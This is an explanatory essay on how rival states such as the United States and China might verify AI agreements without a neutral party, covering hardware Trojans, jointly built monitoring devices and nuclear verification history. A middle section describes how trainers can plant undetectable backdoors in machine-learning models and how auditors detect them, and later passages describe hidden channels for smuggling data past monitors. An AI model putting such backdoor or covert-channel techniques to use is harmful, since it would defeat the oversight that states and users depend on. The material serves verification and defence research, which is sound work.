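# Enforcing international agreements through separate systems built by rival states

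## The problem of a neutral enforcer and the proposal to use several

States that agree to limit something dangerous need a way to learn whether the other side is complying, and usually some consequence if it isn't. So far, people have done most of this work. Inspectors visit sites, analysts study satellite images, and diplomats argue over what the images show. For limits on artificial intelligence, researchers have proposed giving part of the work to machines. A monitoring system is the machines and software that gather evidence and report whether the parties are complying. An enforcer is a system whose findings also trigger a consequence, such as a sanction or a shutdown. Rival states have trouble accepting either kind of system because neither state wants to be subject to a machine the other built, and they may not trust a third party to act in good faith. One proposed answer is for each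 rival to build or audit a system of its own, and for enforcement to follow only when the systems agree.

Suppose two rival states both train large AI models. Each would rather have both limit the size of their training runs than have both keep racing, but neither would want to stop alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a plan for rivals in this position, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts dangerous AI research and the scale of AI training. They made verification a key part of the plan because the parties don't trust each other.

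A can't rely much on a bare promise, because B could cheat for a year before A found out, and A would have lost that time to respond. So A, as the verifier (the party doing the checking), wants to look inside B's data centres. B, as the prover (the party whose conduct is in question), has good reasons to refuse, since A's inspector might copy its models or map its military computing. A machine supplied by A might do the same less noticeably, and might also falsely report a violation. If B supplies the machine instead, A has to worry that it won't report a real violation. Under a mutual limit, each state plays both roles, so each has both sets of worries.

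The fear of copying is plausible. In September 2026, three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, or taking the output of American models to build their own. China called the accusation groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on ways to pace automated AI development, according to amodo in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. amodo argues that verification would let the two countries slow down together without naive trust in one another. This is true only if both countries trust what the verification instruments report, and someone has to build those instruments.

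### Why a neutral supplier may not convince anyone

The history of cipher machines is a reason to doubt that an outsider would be a neutral enforcer, even though an outsider, such as an engineering firm from a neutral country or an international agency, is the natural candidate.

During the Cold War, many governments bought their cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss firm, partly because Switzerland belonged to neither bloc. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. Over the years it sold machines to more than 120 countries, and American and German specialists weakened the ciphers in many of them so that the agencies could read the traffic. The BND sold its share in the 1990s, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF, of Germany, and SRF, of Switzerland, published the story in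 February 2020, drawing on the agencies' internal histories.

Most of the firm's staff did not know the secret, so a customer would have learned very little by questioning them. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he had nothing to confess because nobody had told him. In 1978, while the United States was mediating between Egypt and Israel at Camp David, American codebreakers were reading the Egyptian president's messages home. Swiss neutrality reassured many states outside the rivalry, but not the Soviet Union and China, which had the most to fear from the hidden owners and never bought the machines.

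The Crypto AG case is only an analogy, because the company sold encryption equipment and did not enforce agreements. It does not show that every neutral supplier is a front, but it gives a suspicious government a precedent. A supplier has no good way to answer that suspicion, since Crypto AG also appeared to have a clean record. A firm that is honest when the agreement is signed can also be sold later.

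Using AI for monitoring makes it harder for a third country to act as a neutral enforcer. Lim and Kok describe the United States and China as the makers of the world's most powerful models, so a third country that wanted AI in its monitoring system would probably have to start from an American or a Chinese model. The rival that didn't supply the model might then doubt that the system was neutral.

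### Three arrangements that do without a neutral party

The most direct arrangement is for each side to build its own monitoring system. Both systems monitor the same conduct, and the parties compare the reports. State A then needs to trust only its own system and the sources of its data. That can still be a lot to trust. If state B's sensors supply the data, A depends on B for an accurate record of events, however well A built its software.

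Alternatively, both sides can audit one shared system. Each sends engineers to read the code and examine the chips before anyone switches the machine on, and each keeps a way to check that nobody has altered it since. A's confidence then depends on how well it can find a flaw that B's engineers may have planted. The hardware and software that a party must trust for its own check to be sound is called the trusted computing base. Designers try to keep it small so that it is easier to audit.

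Multi-key custody divides the power to act among several key holders without changing who does the judging. A shutdown, a permit, or the release of frozen money requires enough holders to contribute their keys. The parties could combine this with the other arrangements. For example, A's key holder could wait for the verdict of A's own monitoring system before contributing a key, and B's could do the same.

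Building separate systems has a precedent in software engineering. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced N-version programming in 1977 to make programs more reliable. Two or more teams that don't talk to each other each write a program to the same specification, preferably with different algorithms and in different languages. Another piece of software compares the outputs and picks one, often by majority. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that working separately would make two versions much less likely to contain the same fault. Engineers have since used the method for railway switching and airliner flight control, and have argued about the conjecture for decades.

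For example, suppose an agreement caps each AI training run at 5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and a log shows 10,000 chips running for ten days, each with a rated speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Three teams have each written a program to check such logs. One program multiplies the number of chips by the rated speed and the 864,000 seconds, gets 8.6 × 10²⁴, and reports a violation. The other two use the chips' actual speed, which was 40 per cent of the rated speed. They get about 3.5 × 10²⁴ and report no violation, so the majority clears the run.

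The three programs disagreed because the specification didn't define whether the cap counts rated or actual operations, not because any of them had a bug in the ordinary sense. Their disagreement revealed the gap. If one of the two programs that used the measured speed were removed, the vote would be tied at one to one. A pair of rival states would start with only two versions, which can reveal that something is wrong but can't correct it by majority vote.

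Key splitting has an exact mathematical form. Adi Shamir published it in 1979, and cryptographers call it threshold secret sharing. Let the secret that unlocks some action be the number 5, and do all arithmetic modulo 11, so that the count returns to 0 after 10. Pick a random slope, say 3, and draw the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 11).

Three holders each receive one point on this line: f(1) = 8, f(2) = 0 and f(3) = 3. Any two holders can recover the line, because two points determine it. The first and third, for instance, find the slope as (3 − 8)/(3 − 1) = 6/2 = 3 modulo 11, and then the secret as 8 − 3 = 5. One holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because the point f(1) = 8 fits a secret of 0 with slope 8, a secret of 1 with slope 7, and so on through all eleven possibilities, all equally likely.

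To require k holders instead of two, Shamir replaced the line with a random polynomial of degree k − 1 whose constant term is the secret. Practical systems use very large primes instead of 11.

In the basic scheme, a dealer chooses the secret and distributes the shares. Because the dealer knows everything, rivals would again need a neutral party to fill that role. Cryptographers later found ways for the holders to generate a key jointly, without a dealer. Even then, the mathematics determines only who can act, and the holders may disagree strongly about whether they should.

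### What the parties have to agree on

"The systems agree" can refer to any of three decisions, and proposals are easier to compare once they are apart.

1. What the evidence is. Did this log come from this data centre, is it complete, and has anyone altered it?
2. Whether the evidence shows a violation. If a developer trains for ten days, stops, and then trains for ten more from the saved result, is that one run over the cap or two runs under it?
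3. What follows. A confirmed breach might bring a warning, a fine, a halt to the data centre, or an end to the whole agreement.

A pact can require agreement on one of these decisions but not the others. For example, both governments might have to approve the evidence, while each draws its own conclusion and chooses its own response. Neither could then veto the other's response, but no response would be guaranteed. A fully automatic enforcer combines the three decisions into one process, which makes it fast but means that a dispute over one log can delay every later step.

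For any of the three, the parties need a rule for how many must agree. Under a k-of-n rule, action follows when at least k of n systems or key holders agree. Shamir's example above is 2-of-3. The unanimity rule is the case in which k equals n, so every party has a veto. The parties also need a default for when the systems disagree or one of them stops responding. With two parties, the default decides who has the advantage, though designers can easily treat it as a detail.

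If country B's chips keep running unless both countries' systems vote to stop them, B can block a stop by having its own system vote no or by unplugging it. If the chips instead need a new permit every month, approved by both systems, B loses that protection, and A can idle B's industry by doing nothing. Requiring both systems to approve the permit is equivalent to letting either one order a stop. B holds the same power over A, which might restrain them both or might leave both countries' data centres shut down. Either default can produce deadlock, in which no action is possible because a required party or system withholds agreement. The default determines whether training continues during the deadlock.

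With n = 2 there are no other settings. Under a 1-of-2 rule for penalties the accuser can punish at will, and under a 2-of-2 rule the accused can block. A third system would allow a 2-of-3 rule, under which neither rival has a veto, but then the third system decides every case on which the rivals split, and they are back to looking for a builder whom both believe. (The Soviet Union's 1961 proposal for a three-member council to run test-ban inspections kept the third member and gave all three a veto.)

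The central difficulty is that, with two parties and a unanimity rule, nothing can happen to an accused party unless its own system agrees.

A government might still accept such a rule because the same veto protects an honest state from a false accusation, which is what B feared from A's machine. But the veto also protects a cheating state from a true accusation, so anyone who defends the arrangement has to explain why a cheating state's system would ever report against its owner. One possible explanation is that B had to seal its program before it decided to cheat, and cannot change it without A noticing. Another is that the evidence is so plain that a denial would fool nobody, and would lead A to leave an agreement that B wants to keep. Both explanations depend on engineering and incentives that the voting rule does not provide.

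### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States and China, the two countries that most of these proposals concern, have begun official talks on AI. Lim and Kok reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News noted in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the Chinese statement was one page long and gave little detail.

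The United States and China don't yet use the same name for the subject. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a dialogue on artificial intelligence, while the White House announced one on "Super Intelligence". The difference may only be branding, but separately built monitoring systems need a common specification, which has to begin by defining what it covers.

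Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, found no mechanism for enforcement or verification in the September agreement. She classed the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary, non-binding steps to reduce opacity between rivals. An incident alert is a state's report about itself, and nobody checks it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok interviewed, sees an advantage in such a channel because the two sides don't have to establish strategic trust first.

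Earlier hotlines have not always worked. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. As of mid-November 2026, public statements still did not specify who would staff the new channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

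In the same month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The two leaders came closer to a limit when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this will work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The promise would be hard to check in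 any case, because a strike that a person ordered looks much like one that a person approved without scrutiny when seen from outside.

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no verified limit on AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Researchers from both sides are further along than their governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), in which twelve Chinese and Western authors discuss how the two countries might turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that each could check. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and judge that some mechanisms are more mature than others. They conclude that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take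 more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and the companies that build the models.

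## Whether one side can trust a system that the other built

If A's engineers could reliably find anything that B's engineers had hidden in a machine, the two states could audit one shared monitoring system instead of paying for two. Security research gives little reason to expect such reliable detection in a finished modern chip or a finished neural network. The prospects are better for ordinary software and simple electronics.

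### Hidden changes in a chip

A chip is a slice of silicon that carries transistors, with layers of metal wiring on top. Inspectors can audit one by photographing it layer by layer under an electron microscope and comparing the photographs with the design. This reliably reveals extra wires and transistors, but *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) describes a malicious change that adds no wires or transistors.

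A transistor works because the manufacturer has mixed traces of other elements, called dopants, into particular patches of the silicon. The kind of dopant determines how each patch conducts. Becker and colleagues changed the kind of dopant in a few existing transistors, leaving the wiring as designed, so that a circuit that should have inverted its input always gave the same output.

Researchers showed that such a small change could matter by applying it to a random number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator should produce 128 unpredictable bits, but in the altered version the attacker chooses how many stay unpredictable. If only 32 do, there are about 4 billion possible outputs instead of 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a computer can try them all. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and a standard suite of randomness tests. In a monitoring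 system, the keys that protect A's reports come from a random number generator. If B can guess the keys, B can forge the reports.

In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed that an electron microscope can detect changes to a chip's dopants, which Becker and colleagues had expected microscope inspection to miss. They first stripped the chip down to the layer where the wiring meets the silicon. The method destroys the chip and can need up to 16 times as many images as photographing a metal layer.

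A newer result concerns standard cells rather than dopants. Designers assemble chips from libraries of these small, ready-made circuits. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied published microscope images of four chips from manufacturing generations between 90 and 28 nanometres. In every library, they found cells that compute different things but look the same, or nearly so, from the back of the chip. Usually one cell computes the logical opposite of the other. The problem was worst at 28 nanometres, and leading AI chips have much smaller features. By swapping such cells, they designed a backdoor for a small processor that gives an intruder privileges the processor should refuse.

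Dorschel and colleagues also propose using a program to list the look-alike cells in advance, so that a designer can avoid them with little downside. For rivals, this helps only if both have a say in the design before anyone makes the chip. The paper also assumes that the designer is honest and that the attacker can only swap one library cell for another. They write that no practical defence is feasible against an attacker without such limits. A state that designs a monitoring chip and makes it in its own factory comes close to being that attacker.

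Even with a perfect microscope, A couldn't install a chip that it had taken apart to inspect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report led from the University of Oxford, found no technique for imaging the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to prove that an intact chip is identical to one that inspectors have opened.

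### Backdoors in trained models

A monitoring system may also contain a trained model, such as one that reads logs and flags suspicious training runs. If B trained the model, A has to worry about a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave on inputs that B knows how to produce. For example, the model might flag every run over the cap except those whose timestamps end in a secret pattern of digits.

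Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the worry an exact form. An honest training algorithm takes data and returns a classifier h, which labels every input either +1 or −1. A dishonest trainer runs a different algorithm, which returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

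h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h, where "efficient" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

How hard it is to hide a backdoor depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. A black-box auditor can only give the model inputs and look at the outputs. A white-box auditor also has the weights and the training data, and can run every test that a black-box auditor can, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out. It is therefore harder to hide a backdoor from a white-box auditor.

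Goldwasser and colleagues show how to plant a backdoor in any model that an auditor can't detect if he can only choose inputs and see the outputs. They use a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a private key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The trainer adds a component that checks the fine detail of each input for a valid signature and changes the output when it finds one. An auditor who can't forge signatures won't find an input that triggers the backdoor, however many he tries. The proof assumes only that secure signature schemes exist, which much of the internet's security already depends on.

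The proof covers much less for white-box auditors. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer of the network is random and training adjusts only what comes after it. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone who could efficiently detect the cheating could also solve continuous learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers think is intractable. They give a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer, based on a different hardness assumption.

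These results don't show that B could hide a backdoor in a modern language model from a white-box auditor. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes, the white-box proof requires a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution. Other cryptographers have results that cover language models, but these rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, a tool that remains impractical.

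Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, found another weakness in the 2022 work. In one of its white-box constructions, someone without the key can manipulate the model more effectively than the trainer can with the key. Their own construction works for deep networks and gives the trainer a power no one else has. The trainer holds a secret vector z, and for any input x the network gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, although the two inputs are far apart. A monitor with this backdoor could mistake a forbidden item for a permitted one. Honest and altered networks are so close statistically that no one could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The construction only works under certain conditions, including a random first layer that stays fixed during training and inputs made of whole numbers.

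Auditors have had some success detecting the backdoors that people actually plant in language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs triggers from traces of the poisoned training examples. The method caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. A treaty would need a more reliable method, because this one missed about one poisoned model in eight, and 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. It may also miss a trigger if the designers trained the model not to react to inputs that merely resemble it.

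*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that gives auditors a clue about a backdoor without triggering it. One test model repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with a certain deployment marker. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them triggered the behaviour.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker can plant a backdoor only through the labels of the training examples, a secret rule that is too hard for an auditor to learn is also too hard to plant. If the attack works, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so an auditor with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain a working copy. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's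 success and the auditor's rose together when the rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This gives rival states only limited assurance. The auditor needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which B will not volunteer. Kaneko also excludes backdoors that the attacker writes directly into the weights or hides in the randomness of training, and a state that trains the model can do either.

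A may do better to supervise the training than to inspect the finished system. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest taking control of the random numbers used in training away from the trainer, which two rivals could do by generating them jointly. A picks a random number and sends B a hash commitment to it, a short fingerprint that fixes the number without revealing it. B does the same. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them, and the result is unpredictable if at least one of them chose at random. B must still prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, which takes much more work than running it. The approach also works only when the training recipe is standard, and not when A wanted B's expertise.

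### What nuclear arms control built

Arms controllers have worked on this problem since the 1970s with far simpler machines. Seismometers inside a country make it easier to check whether that country is obeying a ban on nuclear tests, but the host could alter the readings in transit. Encrypting the readings would prevent this, but no host wants a sealed foreign device sending secret messages from its territory.

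Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked out a solution using digital signatures. The instrument sits in a borehole, in a housing that detects tampering, and signs each reading with a private key. The host country can read everything the instrument sends and check the signatures, but can't forge them.

Simmons then found that some signature schemes allow many valid signatures for a single message, and that whoever built the device can send hidden information through the choice among them. He called this a subliminal channel. He came across the problem in 1978, when American officials were considering sensors that would let the Soviet Union count missiles without learning which silos held them. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo in a thousand. Later designers could choose signature schemes that left less room for such messages,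 and stations in the monitoring network of the 1996 test-ban treaty, which has never entered into force, now sign their data. A signature proves that a reading came from a particular instrument, but not that the reading is accurate.

Warhead inspections raised that harder question. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency ran the Trilateral Initiative to find a way to place plutonium from dismantled weapons under international inspection. Inspectors had to confirm what was in a container without learning anything about weapon design. The solution was an information barrier, in which detectors measure the radiation in detail, a computer analyses it behind a shield, and the inspector sees only a red or green light for each of a few questions, such as whether the container holds weapon-grade plutonium and whether there is more than an agreed amount.

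American laboratories showed a working prototype to Russian visitors in 2000, and a Russian laboratory in Sarov demonstrated one in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended. No agreement based on the initiative ever took effect. The engineers had not settled how both parties could trust the same device. The host would insist on controlling any equipment that came near its secrets, so the inspector couldn't be sure that the device's green light was accurate.

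Britain and Norway began a joint project on the same problem in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons and is not allowed to learn how to make them, so Britain had a real reason to protect its secrets. Engineers from the two countries designed an information barrier together and kept it cheap and simple. In an exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles. The Norwegians played the nuclear-armed state, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. Both teams understood the device because they had designed it together, but even these two allies had no accepted way to show that a finished unit matched the design.

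Alexander Glaser and Moritz Kütt of Princeton University used a processor too old to have a relevant backdoor. In 2019 they described an instrument built around the 6502, a 1975 chip that powered the Apple II home computer. Its designers could not have foreseen its use in warhead inspections decades later. The chip has only about 3,500 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed it and simulated the whole circuit. The prototype instrument measured gamma rays and compared them with a stored reference. It remains a laboratory instrument that no treaty has adopted. Someone could also tamper with an old chip today or make a counterfeit, though the 6502's simplicity makes this easier to detect.

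Old processors would be too slow to handle the traffic of a large AI data centre. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, nacicankaya estimates that a link of 400 gigabits per second could carry the traffic in and out of a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. The 6502 handles one byte at a time and runs at about a million cycles per second, so about 50,000 bytes would arrive during each cycle.

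### Making an audit stronger

If opening a device reveals tampering but also destroys the device, the auditor can ask for several copies and open all but one. Suppose B delivers ten copies, and A picks one at random to use and takes the other nine apart. If B tampered with one copy, B succeeds only if A picks that copy, a one in ten chance. If B tampered with two or more, A is certain to open at least one of them. B will worry in turn that A might alter the chosen copy, so both should be present until someone seals it in place. Harack and colleagues propose a joint facility for this kind of testing, because neither state would accept a device back from the other's closed laboratory.

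Random selection works much less well for a whole data centre. If A opens 1,000 of the 100,000 chips at random and B has altered 1,000, the chance that A misses them all is less than 1 in 20,000. But A has a 99% chance of missing a single altered chip. Harack and colleagues accept that random inspection cannot protect a system in which one bad chip is enough to let an intruder in.

Software is easier to audit, because auditors can copy it and compare copies exactly. A can read the source code that B supplies, but the machine runs a version that a program called a compiler has translated into machine instructions. Programmers therefore make builds reproducible by removing everything that makes two compilations differ, such as the date stamped into the file. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools then gets a bit-for-bit identical file, so A and B can each compile the source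 at home and compare the results.

The compiler itself can still be compromised. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles, and can insert the code that does this into any new version of itself, while its own source code shows no sign of it. If A and B both use such a compiler, their builds will match and both will contain the backdoor.

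David A. Wheeler published a defence called diverse double-compiling in 2005. Suppose B supplies a compiler as both source code and a runnable file, and A has a different compiler of its own.

1. A compiles B's source code with A's compiler. The result, X, will not match B's file bit for bit, because different compilers produce different machine instructions. But X should behave in the same way, since it comes from the same source.
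2. A uses X to compile B's source code again, which gives a new file, Y.
3. A compares Y with B's file. If B made its file by compiling the source with an honest copy of the same compiler, the two should be identical.

A hidden trick in B's file will make the comparison fail, unless A's compiler contains the same trick. Wheeler tried the method on several compilers, including the widely used GCC, and it exposed one that someone had corrupted on purpose. A mismatch does not prove bad faith, because a stray date stamp also causes one.

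Diverse double-compiling suits rivals unusually well because A never has to persuade B that A's compiler is trustworthy. B can run the same test with its own compiler. But the test shows only that the compiled file matches the source code. A still has to find any backdoor that B left in the source code, and a corrupted chip could invalidate the result.

Mathematical proof can help one side trust the other's source code. Suppose B claims that no input can make the monitoring program send out more than a hash commitment. A proof of this may take enormous effort to find, but it can be simple to check.

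A small example has two statements, x and y, each true or false, and four conditions: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". The proof that no choice of x and y meets all four starts by supposing that x is false. The first condition then requires y to be true, but the second requires it to be false, so x must be true. The third condition then requires y to be true, but the fourth requires it to be false. A certificate lists which conditions to use at each step, so the program that checks it never has to search for them. B can find its proof by any means, including an AI system that A distrusts, and A can check it with a small program that A's own engineers wrote.

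AI has made such checkers much cheaper to produce. For *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026), at the German company secunet, had AI agents write every proof and line of code for a set of them. For most kinds of certificate, separate agents built two checkers with different verification tools, so a false certificate would have to pass both. In one large test, both accepted all 15,662 proofs. The work also found errors in three existing proof checkers and in five solvers, the programs that search for answers. Four of those solvers had declared solvable problems impossible. These errors give A good reason not to rely on a checker just because everyone else does.

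Philipp's checkers were less separate than two rivals would want, because the agents that wrote the second checker read the definitions behind the first, and one organisation ran the whole project. Philipp also leaves out attacks on the hardware and the operating system, and warns that a specification can be wrong even after reviewers have approved it. Proofs are most useful for the parts of a monitoring system that people can specify exactly, such as the code that computes hash commitments. A proof that a trained model "flags every suspicious training run" would need a formal definition of that phrase, and nobody has one.

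### The case for a jointly verified data centre

Harack and colleagues think rivals could verify rules about AI computation within a few years if they made a serious effort, even though nobody can check a finished leading chip. In their view, the verification hardware can be less advanced. A device that fingerprints network traffic could use chips from an older manufacturing process, which the two states could make together or test after production. They estimate such devices might take as little as several months of focused work.

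One design for letting state A check state B's AI work uses two data centres. B does the work in its own data centre, after A's inspectors have checked the equipment and while sensors watch for tampering. Hardware there computes hash commitments to the code, the data and the results, and A receives only the commitments. Later, B delivers the actual data to a second data centre, preferably in a neutral country, which both states helped to build and both guard. Machines there recompute the commitments, which will not match if B has changed anything. They then run A's tests on the data, send both states the results, and delete the data.

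A never sees B's models, and B need not see all of A's tests, which it could otherwise train its models to pass. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave the neutral data centre unless both states agreed. Each state might keep the right to wipe the data centre's memory if the other tried to seize the centre.

Part of this already works between partners. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, ran a demonstration with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants inspected the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without any of them revealing its data to the others. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that companies and regulators could use the approach at scale today.

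The demonstration is weaker evidence about rivals, because its participants wanted it to succeed and nobody with a state's resources was trying to break it. Such schemes typically rely on confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that hides a computation from whoever operates the machine. The user has to trust a secret key inside the chip, and therefore the chip's maker. Harack's examples are chips made by Nvidia, an American company, which the Chinese government would be reluctant to trust. Harack doubts that current versions would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

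The neutral data centre has a similar weakness. Testing a large model takes advanced AI chips, which neither state can inspect. Cutting the building off from all outside networks would make it harder for a corrupted chip to send secrets out, but the test result still has to leave the building, and the chip could change a fail to a pass. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that building the facility involves security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and they think AI verification depends heavily on whether the facility is feasible.

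nacicankaya takes a darker view and argues that rivals should plan to do without jointly trusted chips altogether. Nuclear researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and in nacicankaya's judgement they failed. Nor is a traffic-fingerprinting device as simple as it sounds. If it reads an optical cable, it needs a sophisticated processor just to turn pulses of light into bits. Securing the supply chain for such a processor takes years even when only one state has to trust it.

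The nuclear record is strong evidence that inspecting a finished device is not enough to justify trusting it. It is weaker evidence about chips that two rivals design and manufacture together, because the nuclear projects used mostly commercial parts. But no pair of rivals has publicly tried joint manufacture, and the British and Norwegian engineers could not fully authenticate a much simpler instrument. Until someone succeeds, a government would be unwise to rely on a shared chip for its security.

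If the two states cannot find a single device that both trust, Harack and colleagues propose that each install a device of its own design on the same cable. Both devices would compute the same commitments, and a mismatch would raise an alarm. nacicankaya proposes a similar arrangement, in which the only shared part is a piece of glass that splits the light.

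## Monitoring designs in which each side runs its own checking machine

The most complete design built around that piece of glass comes from Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device that records everything entering and leaving an AI data centre. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) adds the machines that later check samples of the record. Cankaya published the overview as a draft so that experts would find its mistakes.

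State B owns the data centre, and state A does the checking. As a worst case, Cankaya assumes that B's government and companies are working together to hide banned work, and that A's are working together to steal B's models. Each state relies on its own processors, so the two never have to trust the same chip. The parts that both must trust are optical and simple enough to inspect.

### Recording the traffic

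Suppose a customer sends a question to a language model in B's data centre. The request arrives encrypted, and B's gateway decrypts it and sends it over optical fibre towards the AI chips. On the way it passes through a splitter, which gives a device belonging to A a copy of all the traffic. The splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light in one crosses into the other. It has no electronics and runs no software, and inspectors from both states can examine it under a microscope. The answer goes through the same process on its way out.

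A's device divides the traffic into groups of packets and computes a hash commitment to each group. It does not try to find where one customer's request ends and the next begins. Cankaya keeps the device this simple because fixed circuits with no software leave an attacker very little to exploit.

A's device receives all of B's traffic, so B needs to be sure that the device sends out only hashes. The device's output leaves on a single fibre, where another splitter gives B a copy. B computes hashes of the same traffic and compares them with that copy. If the device sent a piece of a stolen model in place of a hash, B would find a value that it couldn't reproduce.

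This comparison would not catch a message hidden in the exact timing or shape of the light pulses. B therefore converts the signal to electricity and sends it on with its own laser, on its own schedule. B could change the hashes in the process, so one more splitter returns a copy of the new signal to A's device.

The splitters do nothing about data that never reaches them, so guards, inspections and radio sensors are needed to make sure data can't leave the building any other way. Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to others.

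Hashes also protect short messages poorly. Language models produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a typical vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, A could hash all 200,000 possibilities in advance and look up B's answers token by token. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or computing each hash over about a hundred packets.

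B might try to hide messages in its own outgoing traffic. For example, whoever opens an internet connection can usually choose its port number, so choosing between ports 5000 and 5001 sends one bit. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. A component called an active warden prevents this by overwriting port numbers and all similar fields. The new values must be random, because predictable ones would let outsiders hijack connections. But if either state supplied the random numbers, that state could hide messages in them.

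The two states therefore generate the numbers with a joint coin flip, using the same exchange of hash commitments that rivals could use to supervise the training of a model. They combine their two lists of bits by writing 1 wherever the lists differ and 0 wherever they match. If A's bits are 1011 and B's are 0110, the result is 1101. A random bit from A is as likely to flip B's bit as to leave it unchanged, so B can't steer the result. The commitments stop either side from waiting to see the other's list and adjusting its own. Through their splitters, both states can then check that the warden used the agreed numbers in the agreed order.

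A keeps only hashes, so B has to store the traffic itself for as long as A may ask about it. For a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that B would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost.

### Checking one request

Later, A picks a hash at random and challenges B to account for it. The check takes place in a sealed room inside B's data centre so that B's data never leave the site.

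1. A sends the challenge into the room over a link that carries light in only one direction.
2. B supplies the stored traffic behind the hash. It adds a manifest, which lists the customer requests that the traffic contains, and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
3. A's machine and B's machine each hash the traffic and compare the result with the original commitment. If B has changed anything since, the hashes will differ.
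4. Each machine has the model answer the request again and compares the new answer with the recorded one.
5. Each machine screens the request and the answer against the agreement. The model might have to be on an approved list, for instance, and the customer's purpose must not be a forbidden one.
6. The machines compare verdicts. If the verdicts match, the result leaves the room through a splitter that shows it to both states.

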